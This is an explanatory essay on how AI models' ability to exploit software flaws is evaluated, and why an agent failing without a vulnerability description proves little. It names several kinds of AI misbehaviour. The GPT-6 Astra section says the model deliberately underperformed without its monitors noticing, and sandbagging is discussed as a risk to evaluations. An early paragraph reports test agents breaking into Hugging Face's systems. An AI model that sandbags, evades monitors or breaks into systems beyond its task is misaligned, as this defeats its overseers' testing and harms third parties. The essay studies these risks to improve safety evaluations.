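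OpenAI could no longer make that argument for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had. The company had tested Astra on both known and unknown flaws. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

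OpenAI therefore bases its case for releasing Astra on control and trustworthiness. In one set of tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model below the Critical level can still be dangerous. For example, a model that could turn every new patch into an attack but never found an unknown flaw would not meet the first condition for that level. In a real incident, agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical.

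### Why failing without the description proves little

The 7% result depends as much on the agent as on GPT-4. Without descriptions, the multi-agent system that Zhu and colleagues built on GPT-4 exploited 42% of a similar set of flaws. Anyone who had based a safety case on the 7% would have had to rewrite it within months, although the underlying model was much the same. A developer who controls access to a model can at least withdraw it when this happens, but Goemans and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an open model, because people will already have copied it.

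Attackers can also try many targets, and a low success rate such as 7% doesn't by itself make that too expensive. With 1 to 5 successes in 75 attempts, at $3.52 per run, each successful exploit would have cost between $53 and $264. A real attacker would pay more, because most targets don't have a serious flaw to find.

Even a score of zero on a small test would leave a lot of doubt. If a model exploited none of the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still run up to 9%. To get the upper limit below 1%, the model would have to fail on all of about 370 flaws, and those flaws would have to be a fair sample of the ones attackers care about.

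The most serious problem is that an agent's failure without the description is almost no evidence of how it will perform with it. The same GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it had the descriptions. Fang and colleagues were studying one-day vulnerabilities, and they wrote that the attacker in such cases "has the description of the vulnerability". The agent's failure without descriptions, which they called fortunate, therefore offers no protection against the attackers they were studying.

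### Why failing with the description proves more

An agent given a description can ignore it and search for the flaw itself, so if it uses information sensibly, it should do at least as well with the description as without it. Its score with descriptions is therefore a rough upper limit on its score without them. A model that exploits 3% of flaws with descriptions should rarely exploit more than 3% without them, but one that exploits 3% without them could exploit anywhere from 3% to 100% with them.

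In inability arguments generally, failing an easy version of a task is better evidence than failing a hard one, which is why Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways to cause harm.

A description can also make an agent do worse, by drawing its attention to a difficult flaw when there is an easier one nearby. This is probably part of why AutoGPT did better on CVE-Bench without descriptions. The effect could be large on software with many flaws. Suppose a program has 20 independent flaws, and an agent has a 50% chance of finding each one and a 10% chance of exploiting each one it finds. It then has a 64% chance of exploiting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), but a tester who pointed it to a single flaw would record a success rate of 10%. Testers can reduce this problem by running the test both with and without the description, counting any real exploit as a success even if it uses a different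 flaw, and basing the safety case on the higher score.

A badly designed agent can fail with or without the description. The other nine models in the 2024 experiment scored zero even with the descriptions, but Fang and colleagues noticed that they seemed much worse at using tools. Those models might have done better with agent software that suited them. Some failures may also have been refusals. When Zhu and colleagues tested their multi-agent system on Llama 3.1 405B, the model exploited nothing, but it also refused 31% of the time. A model that refuses may still be able to exploit the flaw, and people who have a copy of the model can retrain it to refuse less.

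Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and agent software, and retrain the model on examples of the task, until more work brings little improvement. They warn that even this might not match what a government could achieve by training a model on its own secret collection of vulnerabilities, so they suggest setting the score that counts as worrying lower than seems necessary.

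A test with too few attempts can also miss an ability. An agent with a 2% chance of success per independent attempt has a 90% chance of failing five attempts out of five, but a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software may be able to make that many attempts.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. It did so when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, which isn't evidence that it would do so unprompted. Astra's cyber scores are so high that sandbagging hardly matters for its rating. But a low score from a similarly capable model would be harder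 to trust, whether or not the test included a description.

### Which attackers have a description?

Anyone attacking a one-day vulnerability can read its description, which is public by definition, and can usually get the patch too. The patch helps them attack systems where it hasn't been installed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), points out that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it".

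Google has published two sets of findings about how attackers use this information. For Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, researchers looked at how many flaws people disclosed and exploited between January and August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news article about the findings, gives these figures:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
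|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |
| The same, as a monthly average | 10.6 | 17.6 |

The monthly rate of exploited flaws therefore rose by about two thirds. Google's researchers attribute this to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study patches, announcements and published proofs of concept than to look for unknown flaws. The figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The number of disclosures also rose sharply, so attackers had more flaws to choose from.

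An AI system that finds flaws can help attackers who can't find them themselves. In one of Google's examples, an agent built by the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software without human help. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and within seven days it had seen five more. As AI systems find and publish more vulnerabilities, a model that can only exploit known ones becomes more useful to attackers, even if the model doesn't improve.

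In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had automated the whole process. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that their system used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without asking a person. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

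The finding doesn't include a success rate. Google's researchers found victims' data on the attackers' server, but the server also held tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from other attacks. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attackers did use the system to get into organisations.

Google says attackers would choose patched flaws because they have only a limited amount of material to examine. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which the flaw's location was often the most useful thing to know. An agent that compares the patched and unpatched versions has very little code left to search.

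### Which test fits which threat?

Attackers differ in what they know, so no single test condition covers all of them.

| Threat | What the attacker has | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on systems whose owners haven't installed a published patch | The CVE text, usually the patch, sometimes a public exploit | With the description and web access |
| Attacks soon after a patch comes out, before anyone explains the flaw | The old and new versions of the code | With the patch but no description |
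| Attacks on one organisation through any known flaw | The names and versions of its software | Without the description, but with web access |
| Attacks using a secret flaw that the attacker has bought | A private description | With the description but no web access, on flaws newer than the training data |
| Attacks using a flaw that the attacker has to discover | The target, sometimes its source code | Without the description or web access |

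Only the last threat matches what benchmark designers call the zero-day setting. The automated system that Google found belongs in the second row. Neither CyberGym nor ExploitBench tests that threat in isolation, because both give the agent a written description along with the patch.

The same flaw can also move from one row to another. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management software from the company PaperCut before there was a patch. At that point, an attacker had to discover the flaws or get them from someone who had. After the disclosure, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day, Riley reports. A campaign that began four days after the disclosure, and probably also relied on language models, hit hundreds of organisations. By then, the attackers needed only public information, so a model's failure to find the flaws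 unaided would have been irrelevant.

### Why test without the description at all?

The best reason is that some attacks happen before anyone can install a patch. An organisation can protect itself against a one-day vulnerability by updating quickly, but it can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. If a model gave many more people the ability to find such flaws, the damage could be much harder to contain. A test with the description can't detect that change, because two models can be equally good at exploiting flaws described to them and still differ greatly in how often they find one unaided.

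These attacks are common enough to matter. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google also counted 127 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025. If the two counts cover the same flaws, attackers exploited about 70% of them before a patch was available. The counting rules may differ, and neither count shows how many victims each flaw had. Attackers often keep a secret flaw to themselves, while many groups can attack a public one.

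Another figure that seems to support the same point is easy to misread. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation comes, on average, a week before the patch. A few extreme cases can produce such an average even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days.

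In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google discovered the flaw first and worked with the software's maker to patch it.

Testing without the description is therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is not. A model that often succeeds without the description clearly has a dangerous skill, provided that it didn't memorize the flaws in training. Failure doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, because the same model might succeed with a better agent or a larger budget.

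Old CVEs with their descriptions removed are also only a stand-in for unknown flaws. Searching current software, as OpenAI did with Astra, is closer to the real threat and ensures that the model hasn't learned about the flaws in training. But this kind of test is hard to use as evidence of inability, because if the model finds nothing, the testers can't tell whether it missed the flaws or there were none within its reach.
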